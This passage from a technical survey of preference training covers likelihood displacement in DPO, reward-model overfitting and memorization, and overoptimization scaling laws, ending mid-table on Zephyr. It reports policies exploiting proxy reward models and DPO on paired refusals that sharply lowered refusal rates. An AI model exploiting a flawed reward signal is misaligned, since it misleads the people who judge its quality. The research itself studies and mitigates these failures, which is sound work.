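- $\mathcal{G}$ is the prediction gap, the model's probabilities minus the target. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the second is the target, the gap is (0.6, −0.7, 0.1). The update therefore raises the second token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) and lowers the other two.
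- $\mathcal{K}$ is the similarity between the examples, meaning how much a parameter change made for $u$ also moves the logits on $o$.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the normalization. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, because probabilities must sum to one.

In SFT, the gap between the model's prediction and the example response raises that response's probability, and similar text gains some probability too. When Ren and Sutherland trained models on chosen responses, rephrased versions of those responses became more likely at first, then less likely as this effect weakened and normalization outweighed it. Versions with the words scrambled became less likely throughout.

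DPO has two prediction gaps with opposite signs, one for each response in the pair. Both are multiplied by $\beta$ and by the weight $\sigma(-m)$ from the DPO gradient. DPO pushes the chosen response up much as SFT does, so its different curves must come from the downward push on the rejected response.

### The squeezing effect

Consider a downward push of strength $s$ on token $y$, in a simplified model where only the final layer changes. The gap formula gives the new logits:

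$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + s\,p_i \;\; (i \neq y), \qquad z_y \leftarrow z_y - s\,(1 - p_y)$$

Every other token's logit rises in proportion to the probability $p_i$ that the token already had. The most likely token gains the most, and after normalization the less likely ones can end up with less than before. The table works this out for four tokens with $s = 1$:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
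|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.0% | 79.9% | 59.4% |
| B | 20.0% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9.9% | 6.2% | 12.5% |
| D | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.11% |

Lowering the probability of token D, which was already near zero, still raises the probability of token A by 10 percentage points. Nearly all of that increase comes from tokens B and C, which the update did not target. Lowering the probability of A, the likely token, spreads its probability over the others.

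Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the pushed token always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains. The remaining tokens tend to lose probability, and this tendency is stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the pushed token is less likely. Off-policy pairs create these conditions, because the policy may give the rejected response very little probability. Repeated epochs create them too, since each pass makes the rejected response less likely, although the shrinking weight $\sigma(-m)$ slows this.

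The proof covers only a downward push with no accompanying upward push. At the first token where two responses differ, both share the same preceding text, and in the simplified model the chosen response's upward pull cancels the squeeze, so only the logits of the two competing tokens change. After that token the contexts differ, so the cancellation is incomplete and squeezing can dominate. Ren and Sutherland leave open how the two forces combine over a whole response, so the evidence for squeezing in real DPO runs comes from measurements.

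### Curves from DPO runs

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion. They used 5,000 pairs at a time from either Anthropic's HH dataset, which people labeled, or UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, answers to other prompts, and random text.

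Over up to eight epochs of DPO, the probability of the chosen response typically rose slightly and then fell, though more slowly than that of the rejected response. Rephrasings of the chosen response fell faster than the original, whose probability the DPO loss directly pushes up. Rephrasings of the rejected response fell faster still. The model learned to separate the two kinds of response while making both less likely.

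To find where the missing probability went, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the chosen responses. The sum of these log probabilities rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, so probability was concentrating on the model's top choice at each position, as the squeezing effect predicts. For comparison, SFT at a similar learning rate raised the log probability of the chosen responses from −130 to −90. Because each prediction was measured given the preceding text of the chosen response, the results do not show which complete response the model would write. Some samples from the trained models did degenerate into repeated phrases, a common symptom of overly peaked distributions.

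Ren and Sutherland compared DPO runs that started after 0, 1 and 10 epochs of SFT, and found that response probabilities fell faster after more SFT. They argue that SFT on chosen responses sharpens the distribution and leaves rejected responses less likely when DPO begins.

More recent work describes similar curves. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes "absolute drift," in which the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fall, from squeezing and from "valley collapse," in which the probabilities of already unlikely responses fall disproportionately. *ACPO* (2026) reports absolute drift in models that process images and text. Under standard DPO, the chosen response's implied reward rose early and then declined markedly after step 1,000.

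### Training on both responses before DPO

If squeezing comes from pushing down unlikely responses, making the rejected responses more likely before DPO should weaken it. Ren and Sutherland tested this with Qwen1.5-1.8B and 5,000 human-labeled HH pairs. They ran two epochs of SFT on each of two models, using only the chosen responses for one and both the chosen and rejected responses for the other, and then trained both models with identical DPO.

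In the second model, the tracked responses lost probability more slowly during DPO, and the top-ranked tokens ended with less probability than in the first. Two AI judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, then compared the two models' answers to about 1,000 test prompts:

| DPO epochs | Win rate of SFT on both, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate of SFT on both, Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
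| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The model trained on rejected responses was slightly worse before DPO and better afterward. The judges agreed that there was a gain but not on its size. The modified SFT stage also used twice as many examples, so extra training may account for part of the difference. Within the modified pipeline, the four-epoch model beat the six-epoch model 63% of the time according to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 53% according to Claude 3 Haiku. This is some evidence that the last two epochs made the model worse, although 53% is close to even.

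### Pairs whose responses are too similar

Squeezing cannot be the whole explanation, because displacement also occurs when the preferred and dispreferred responses are single tokens and so share the same context. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Each of their prompts asked whether the model would say a given statement, and they chose which one-word answer to prefer. After one epoch of SFT on such answers, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with up to ten runs per word pair.

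| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Other forms of "no"; also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no"; also "yes" and "Yeah" |
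| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure"; also "Maybe," "No" and "Never" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. The largest fall in the table is benign because Llama-3-8B's probability moved from "Yes" to variants a reader would hardly notice, such as a lowercase "yes" or one with a leading space. OLMo-1B's shift from "No" toward "Yes" is catastrophic because it reversed the answer.

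The table gives the largest fall between any two steps, but the full results show that some of the harmful shifts were temporary. After 5 steps of training to prefer "No" to "Never," OLMo-1B's probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. By step 25, other forms of "no" had gained the most. Llama-3-8B's gains for "Maybe," "No" and "Never" also appeared early, and by step 100 the chosen "Sure" was again well above its starting probability. Repeating the update eventually corrected these answers, but ordinary training may visit each pair only a few times, so it could end during the harmful phase.

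This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and each token has its own list, the unembedding. A token's score, or logit, is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. DPO on a pair of single-token responses moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This also raises the logit of any other token whose unembedding points in a similar direction.

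Suppose unembeddings had just two numbers, one for how negative an answer is and one for how mild it is. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, −1) and "Yes" (−2, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding by (2, 1) − (3, −1) = (−1, 2), toward answers that are less negative and milder. The inner products with this direction are 0 for "No," −5 for "Never" and 4 for "Yes," so the update lowers "Never" as intended but raises "Yes" instead of "No." The subtraction cancels what the two negative answers have in common, and the small difference that remains points toward "Yes."

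This mechanism requires the hidden embedding to change. Razin and colleagues prove that if the embedding stays fixed, training on one pair of single-token responses cannot lower the chosen token's probability. The squeezing analysis, by contrast, keeps the hidden features fixed and changes only the final layer. The two distinct mechanisms can both operate in the same run.

### A similarity score for whole responses

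For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $s_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over the positions of the chosen response, and $s_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle s_w, s_l \rangle - \|s_w\|^2$$

The inner product $\langle s_w, s_l \rangle$ estimates how much training against the rejected response also lowers the probability of the chosen one. The squared length $\|s_w\|^2$ estimates how much training toward the chosen response raises its probability. A higher score predicts more displacement. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as freely adjustable and replaces a set of varying coefficients with one constant, so the score needed an empirical test.

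The researchers scored pairs from UltraFeedback and from a human-labeled part of AlpacaFarm, then selected groups of 512 pairs at five points between the lowest and highest scores. They trained a separate model on each group for one epoch. On UltraFeedback, each higher-scoring group showed more displacement than the one before it, in all the models tested. Chosen responses became more probable in the lowest-scoring groups and much less probable in the highest-scoring ones. Two simpler measures, the number of edits separating the responses and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

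Length strongly affects the raw score. Hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. As a result, pairs with high scores often have a rejected response longer than the chosen one. Removing these pairs would favor data in which the chosen response is longer, so Razin and colleagues filtered with a length-normalized score.

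### When refusal training reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undermine safety training. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and had each model generate two responses to each unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. They used a judge model to identify refusals and marked a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal. When both responses were refusals or neither was, they used a reward model to pick the preferred one. More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

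After one epoch of DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. The training set had about 370 prompts and the batch size was 32, so one epoch was only about 12 updates, though the learning rate was five times DPO's usual default. As in the "No" and "Never" experiment, training the model to prefer one refusal to another moved probability toward compliance.

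The researchers compared three remedies: adding an SFT term to the loss, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, and using new pairs from the benchmark, each with one refusal and one non-refusal that people had labeled.

| Training | Change in chosen log probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
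| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering kept mostly pairs that contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made refusals drop again. Having far less data in the filtered runs could also have limited the drop, but training on the human-labeled pairs avoided it without such a reduction.

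### From single updates to long runs

Displacement can also build up across pairs that would be harmless alone. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared one gradient step on a single pair with one step on a whole dataset. The single-pair step made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It barely affected most other responses, although one similar in meaning to the chosen response also became more likely. After the step on the whole dataset, many chosen responses were less likely.

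Under their theory, if responses did not influence one another, a response would gain probability whenever its share of wins in the data exceeded the share the model predicts. At the start of DPO the predicted share is one half, so a response that won its only comparison should always gain. The observed losses must therefore come from interactions between responses. Kim and colleagues attribute these interactions to similarities in meaning, which let an update on one pair change the probabilities of responses in another.

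Over many epochs, a small group of pairs comes to dominate these interactions. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) added up each pair's weight $\sigma(-m)$ over training. In GPT-2 runs with 1,000 pairs, the top 10% of pairs held about 11% of the total weight early on and 40–44% after 1,000 epochs. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the weights also became concentrated within three epochs. Their theory assumes that every pair can be ranked as labeled and that the model responds almost linearly to parameter changes. Under these assumptions, the direction of a very long run depends only on the pairs that are hardest to separate.

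Extra epochs therefore increasingly train the model on the pairs it has not yet learned, which may include mislabeled pairs and pairs with nearly identical responses. If so, later updates would be more likely to cause displacement, but this is a conjecture.

### Why a fall can accompany improvement

The probability of a chosen response can fall even when training is working as intended. A label shows only that the chosen response beat one alternative, and both may be mediocre. The ideal policy from the DPO derivation multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{\,r/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{\,r/\beta}$ over responses from the reference model. A chosen response should become less likely if its $e^{\,r/\beta}$ is below that average, even if the rejected response is worse.

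Some decline is also unavoidable when the pairs come from the reference model. Averaged over all its responses, the change in log probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

Any change in the policy makes the reference model's responses less likely on average. Chosen responses can still become more likely if rejected ones become less likely by enough, but the DPO loss does not require the probability of chosen responses to rise.

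The experiments support this argument. In Ren and Sutherland's ordinary pipeline, the chosen responses lost probability during DPO, but after four epochs the model beat its SFT starting point in 67% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 64% of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku. In the filtered refusal runs, the chosen refusals became much less likely while the refusal rate rose, presumably because the models shifted to other refusals. Razin and colleagues themselves note that DPO has successfully improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting.

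The chosen response's log probability changed in the same way when refusals collapsed, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. Telling them apart requires examining what the model now writes, which is easy when responses can be sorted into refusals and non-refusals but much harder for open-ended answers.

### Remedies compared by mechanism

An SFT term adds $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Razin and colleagues show that this term pushes up the chosen response's log probability in proportion to the squared norm of that log probability's gradient, however large the margin becomes. Meta used such a term for Llama 3. The term directly supports the probability of the chosen response, including any flaws in it. In the refusal experiment, it kept the refusal rate from falling but raised it less than filtering did.

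A penalty on decline applies only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. DPO-Positive, a variant that Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts the size of that fall in log probability, times a constant, from the log-ratio difference. In the earlier "blue" and "green" example, DPO gave the same loss of 0.55 in two cases. In the first, the chosen response gained 0.5 in log probability and the rejected one lost 2.5. In the second, the chosen response lost 1 and the rejected one lost 4. With a penalty constant of 5, the loss stays at 0.55 in the first case, but in the second the margin becomes 0.1 × (3 − 5) = −0.2 and the loss rises to 0.80. DPO-Positive therefore distinguishes the two outcomes, but it also penalizes benign displacement.

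Other methods limit the push against the rejected response. Losses with a finite target margin do this in long runs, but limiting the margin is not enough to keep the chosen response's probability from falling. When Razin and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment with IPO, the chosen log probabilities fell by 73.4 for Gemma and 65.9 for Llama. Giving the rejected response a smaller weight than the chosen one helps more directly, because it adds an upward push on the chosen response of the same form as the SFT term. *ACPO* also treats the two responses asymmetrically. In its experiments, the chosen response's implied reward rose by about 8.5 and held steady, while most of the change occurred in the rejected response. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence in the objective from which DPO is derived.

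On-policy pairs reduce squeezing because the rejected response is one the model was already likely to produce. Lowering its probability is therefore more like lowering that of token A in the earlier table than that of token D. But two samples from the same model can be very similar, and the pairs that sharply reduced refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment were on-policy. Generating new responses can therefore worsen the other cause of displacement, similarity between the paired responses, unless developers also select pairs that differ in the way that matters.

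## Experiments with reward models trained on human comparisons

A reward model's loss has the same logistic form as DPO's, so repeated passes over fixed pairs can keep widening the gaps between its scores. Since InstructGPT, many developers have trained reward models for only one epoch. Later experiments have had mixed results on whether a second or third epoch does harm, and in one that compared extra passes with extra data, only the extra data helped. The policy then trains against the reward model's scores, so errors in those scores can lead to overoptimization.

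### InstructGPT's single epoch

The InstructGPT reward model had 6 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 contractors' rankings of responses to some 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for one epoch. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but with more than one epoch the loss on held-out comparisons quickly worsened.

The reward model overfit within a single pass when it was first trained on all the pairs shuffled into one dataset. When a contractor ranks nine responses, each response appears in eight of the 36 pairs, so shuffling them can update the model on the same response up to eight times per epoch. The pairs also contain less information than their number suggests. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so recording a ranking takes about 18.5 bits, while 36 unrelated yes-or-no labels would take 36. If a contractor misplaces one response,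 up to eight labels can be wrong.

The solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together in a batch and average the usual reward-model loss over them. The model scores each response once, and all of that response's pairs contribute to the same update. With 64 prompts, a batch could hold up to 2,304 comparisons. Grouping the pairs this way took less compute and greatly improved both accuracy and loss on held-out pairs.

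Validation loss is not always the best guide to how long to train. InstructGPT's SFT models also began to overfit on validation loss after one epoch, but Ouyang and colleagues trained them for 16 epochs because human ratings of their responses kept improving.

### Mistakes on rarely compared responses

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, attribute reward-model overfitting to responses with few comparisons. Suppose response A has a true score of 1, while B and C have true scores of 0. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that one comparison favors C with probability 0.27. If it does, training to convergence pushes C's score above A's without limit, and a policy optimized against the reward model learns to always write C.

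Stopping early prevents this. If all the scores start equal and each response has its own parameter, one gradient step changes each score in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses. In a typical dataset, A beats B 731 times and loses 269 times. Even if C wins its only comparison, against A, the net wins are 461 for A, 1 for C and −462 for B, so A still ranks first. With more steps, the gap between A's and B's scores settles near its true value of 1, while C's score keeps rising.

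Iterative data smoothing aims to keep this protection in longer training. Each pair has a label $y$, the probability that the recorded winner is really better, which starts at 1. If $g$ is the winner's score minus the loser's, each epoch has two steps:

1. Update the reward model on the current labels, using the loss $-y \log \sigma(g) - (1-y) \log \sigma(-g)$.
2. Move each label part of the way toward the model's own estimate:

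$$y \leftarrow (1-\kappa)\, y + \kappa\, \sigma(g)$$

Zhu and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.7 for language models. If the model gives a recorded winner a probability of 0.6 after the first epoch, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The reward gap that minimizes the loss for that pair is then $\log(0.72/0.28) = 0.94$ instead of infinity. If the model gives the winner a probability of only 0.3, the label becomes 0.51, which trains the model toward a near tie. This helps when the recorded label is a mistake, but it also weakens correct labels on unusual pairs.

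The researchers tested the method on pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset. They replaced the human labels with labels sampled from the preferences of a 6-billion-parameter reward model. With ordinary training, reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one to two epochs. With smoothing, the test loss kept falling until it leveled off. Ordinary training reduced accuracy much less on a second dataset of summaries.

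They then used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter policy against each kind of reward model, using the reward model checkpoint with the lowest validation loss in both cases. Within a few thousand steps, the 6-billion-parameter model's scores began to fall for the policy trained against the ordinary reward model, while they kept rising for the other policy. Choosing the best epoch for the ordinary reward model therefore did not prevent overoptimization.

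Smoothing still needs a stopping rule. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the updates stop only when every label is one half and all the scores are equal, which would erase everything the model had learned. They also found it helpful to return to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch.

### Training for two or more epochs

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, questioned the one-epoch rule. They trained 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs, using three learning rates. Most had 7 or 8 billion parameters and a few had 70 billion. The models trained on 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, 80,000 pairs selected from existing preference datasets, or both. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and on most of them the reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones.

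The researchers listed the best reward model for each of 18 combinations of starting model and training data. Eight of these models had trained for two epochs. A reward model can therefore reach high accuracy with a second epoch, but the list does not isolate that epoch's effect, because the learning rate and random seed also varied.

Malik and colleagues also ran PPO with 17 of the reward models and found that training for several epochs did not inherently make the resulting policies worse. This test could easily miss a small harm, because reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. The reported results also come from the best checkpoint of each PPO run, which would hide a late decline.

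A footnote in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports a more direct comparison. They used a large reward model to label pairs of responses for training smaller ones. Training a smaller model for four epochs instead of one made no difference to the large model's scores for responses optimized against the smaller model. Training for one epoch on four times as much data raised those scores substantially.

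In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on two datasets with human labels. The models were most accurate on held-out pairs after one epoch and slightly less accurate after three.

| Experiment | Who or what made the labels | Effect of more than one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors | Validation loss quickly worsened |
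| Zhu and colleagues | A reward model, with random variation | Overfitting after one to two epochs |
| Malik and colleagues | GPT-4o and a mix of existing datasets | Two epochs for 8 of the 18 best models |
| Gao and colleagues | A reward model, without random variation | No change in response quality after four |
| Verhoeven and colleagues | The users who wrote the prompts | Accuracy fell from 65% to 63% and from 72% to 69% after three |

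The experiments may disagree partly because they measured different things. Long training can inflate a reward model's scores, which widens the gap between the two responses in a pair even when the model ranks them wrongly. As with DPO margins, oversized gaps raise the average loss when some rankings are wrong but don't change accuracy, so validation loss can worsen while benchmark accuracy holds steady. Inflation cannot explain the results of Verhoeven and colleagues, whose models also lost accuracy.

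Inflated scores can also change the policy. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the policy will move further from the reference model unless developers rescale the scores or raise $\beta$.

Random errors in the labels are another possible explanation. Contractors often disagree, and Zhu and colleagues drew their labels at random, so both datasets contained labels that went against the more likely choice. Gao and colleagues always labeled the higher-scoring response as the winner, which left no random errors to memorize in later epochs. GPT-4o's labels may also be more consistent than those of dozens of people. Because these experiments also differ in model size, data and learning rate, we can't tell from them how much the random errors matter.

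### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven and colleagues trained past the best epoch to study memorization. They used two datasets in which people chose between responses to their own prompts. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 users, with responses from 21 language models. Their English-language subset of Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs from about 770 users, and the same Llama model wrote every response.

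For each dataset, they trained a separate 1-billion-parameter reward model on each of 25 subsets for three epochs. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and held out of the other five. All of a user's pairs were included or held out together, so a model could not learn a held-out user's tastes from their other choices.

The *counterfactual memorization* of a pair is the difference that including it in training makes to the model's prediction for it:

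$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the reward model gives the user's actual choice, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the trained models. If the 20 models trained on a pair give the user's choice an average probability of 0.95, and the five trained without it give an average of 0.40, the pair's memorization is 0.55. If both averages are 0.95, the memorization is zero, because the models could predict the choice from other pairs.

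Most pairs had low memorization. To see what set the others apart, the researchers trained a small network to predict each pair's memorization from features of its responses, its user and its source. How clearly people preferred the chosen response was one of the strongest predictors in both datasets. When people had a clear preference, reward models' predictions became very confident on pairs they had trained on, but improved much less on held-out pairs.

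Verhoeven and colleagues say this misallocates the model's capacity to memorize. Ideally, a reward model would handle easy pairs with general rules and memorize only the difficult exceptions. Their explanation is that widening the gap on an easy pair is a safe way to reduce the training loss.

The training method may have contributed to this pattern in PRISM, because the loss included a term based on how far apart users had rated the two responses. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term. A hard pair can receive large updates and still end with an uncertain prediction if similar pairs have conflicting labels, so the pattern does not necessarily conflict with Sasaki and Sato's finding that hard pairs dominate the later updates in DPO.

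The reward models also learned shortcuts. In PRISM, they learned to favor the styles of particular language models and memorized cases in which users chose otherwise. They favored longer and more complex responses on unseen pairs, and had to memorize cases in which users preferred brief ones, sometimes a single word. They easily learned to favor responses that complied with a request but had to memorize preferences for refusals.

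High training accuracy can hide these shortcuts because the reward model has memorized many of the exceptions to them. During reinforcement learning, the policy produces new text, which the reward model can score only by using the shortcuts.

These results are correlational and do not prove what causes memorization, and the estimate for each pair is noisy because it relies on five held-out models. A smaller run with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. All the memorization scores come from models trained for three epochs, so they do not measure how much the second and third epochs added.

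### How reward-model errors reach the policy

Measuring overoptimization takes a large number of judgments about a policy's responses, which would be expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues instead let InstructGPT's reward model play the part of the human annotators. They call this the gold reward model. The experiment had four steps:

1. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, of which the researchers set aside 10% for validation.
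2. Smaller reward models, called proxies, trained on those labels. They had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters trained with PPO to get high scores from a proxy, usually with no KL penalty.
4. The gold model scored the policy's responses as training went on.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the initial one. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score follows

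$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. This makes $d$ roughly proportional to the number of steps, so the formula also describes how quality changes over training.

The peak is where the slope is zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - b \log d - b = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = \exp\left(\frac{a}{b} - 1\right)$$

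The second derivative is $-b/d$, which is negative for positive $b$, so this point is a maximum. Substituting $d^*$ into the formula gives a peak gain of $R(d^*) = b\,d^*$. The gain returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times as far from the initial policy as the peak.

Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$. The gold score peaks at $d^* = 4.5$, a KL divergence of 20, with a gain of 1.8. It falls back to its starting value at a KL divergence of 148. If a better proxy lowers $b$ to 0.3, the peak moves to a KL divergence of 106 and the gain rises to 3.1.

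According to this formula, stopping too early costs less than stopping too late:

| Distance from the initial policy | KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5\,d^*$ | 0.25 | 85% |
| $d^*$ | 1 | 100% |
| $2\,d^*$ | 4 | 61% |
| $e\,d^*$ | 7.4 | 0% |

These shares are the same for any positive $a$ and $b$. A developer who is unsure exactly where the peak is therefore has reason to stop somewhat before their best estimate of it.

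Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ and nearly the same $a$, so the policy improved more and for longer. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Its effect was similar to stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their settings.

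The formula is an empirical fit for reinforcement learning. It implies an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it cannot be right for very small changes. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, the fitted curve is instead $d\,(a - b\,d)$. Researchers have since also fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO.

A more basic limitation is that the gold model only approximates human judgment. If it shares a bias with the proxy, such as a preference for long answers, the policy can exploit that bias without lowering the gold score. People might therefore notice a decline in quality before the gold score falls.

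### How far a given dataset can take the policy

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold score, but they found no simple rule relating $a$ and $b$ to the size of the dataset. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one for the best gain that a dataset can support. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. A policy trained on $M$ comparisons can then improve the average reward by at most

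$$s \sqrt{2 \min\{d^2,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $d^2$ is the KL divergence from the initial policy, and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt.

Each term in the minimum is a separate limit. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about $s\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the mean. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, the data can at best identify the best of those. The KL divergence also limits improvement, because always choosing the best of $N$ responses requires a divergence of about $\log N$. The two limits meet when the KL divergence is about $\log(pM)$. Beyond that, the policy can keep changing, but the comparisons contain no information that could improve it further.

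The KL divergence that developers allow should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Returns to data diminish quickly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The bound holds regardless of how the reward model learns from the data, so training for more epochs on the same comparisons cannot raise it. This fits the earlier result that four epochs were no better than one.

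The new bound adds to Gao and colleagues' older law more than it replaces it. In both, the gain at first grows roughly in proportion to $d$. The new bound levels off once the data run out, while the older law also describes the decline that follows.

To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for one epoch and used each to choose among as many as 8,192 responses per prompt. For every dataset size, they recorded the highest gold score that any number of candidates produced. They then checked how well four functions of $M$ explained those peaks. For the smallest proxy, trained on labels without random errors, the results were:

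| Function of $M$ | Share of variance explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The peak clearly grows much more slowly than the dataset, but the exact form is less certain. The two logarithmic curves in the table fit almost equally well. When the researchers drew the labels at random according to the gold model's preferences, which changed about a third of the labels, $\log M$ fit the smallest proxy's results slightly better. For the larger proxies with error-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better, and the difference was statistically significant.

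The experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of existing responses that approximates reinforcement learning, neither of which updates a policy's parameters. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8, while reinforcement learning generally peaks at a larger divergence. It is still unknown whether the rule holds for trained policies or for comparisons made by people.

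## Experiments that train a language model on a fixed set of pairs

The chat model Zephyr-7B scored best after three epochs of DPO on the same pairs. In another well-known DPO experiment, models trained to summarize Reddit posts often began to get worse a quarter of the way through their first epoch. Both results can be true because the experiments used different data, models and judges, and measured different parts of training. In the Reddit experiments, the policy's distance from the reference model predicted the quality of its responses, but its loss and its accuracy on preference pairs did not.

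### Zephyr's three epochs

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that a Hugging Face team built from Mistral 7B without human labels. The team began with SFT on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then took preference pairs from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Other models had written all the responses, so the pairs were off-policy from the start.

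The team set $\beta$ to 0.1 and used batches of 32 pairs, so an epoch took about 2,000 updates. The learning rate rose to $5 \times 10^{-7}$ over the first 10% of the run and then fell linearly.

After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked its training pairs almost perfectly, which the team took as a sign of strong overfitting. Its chat scores were nevertheless best after three epochs:

| Training applied to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval win rate |
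|---|---|---|
| DPO for one epoch, no SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT for one epoch | 6.64 | 85.7% |
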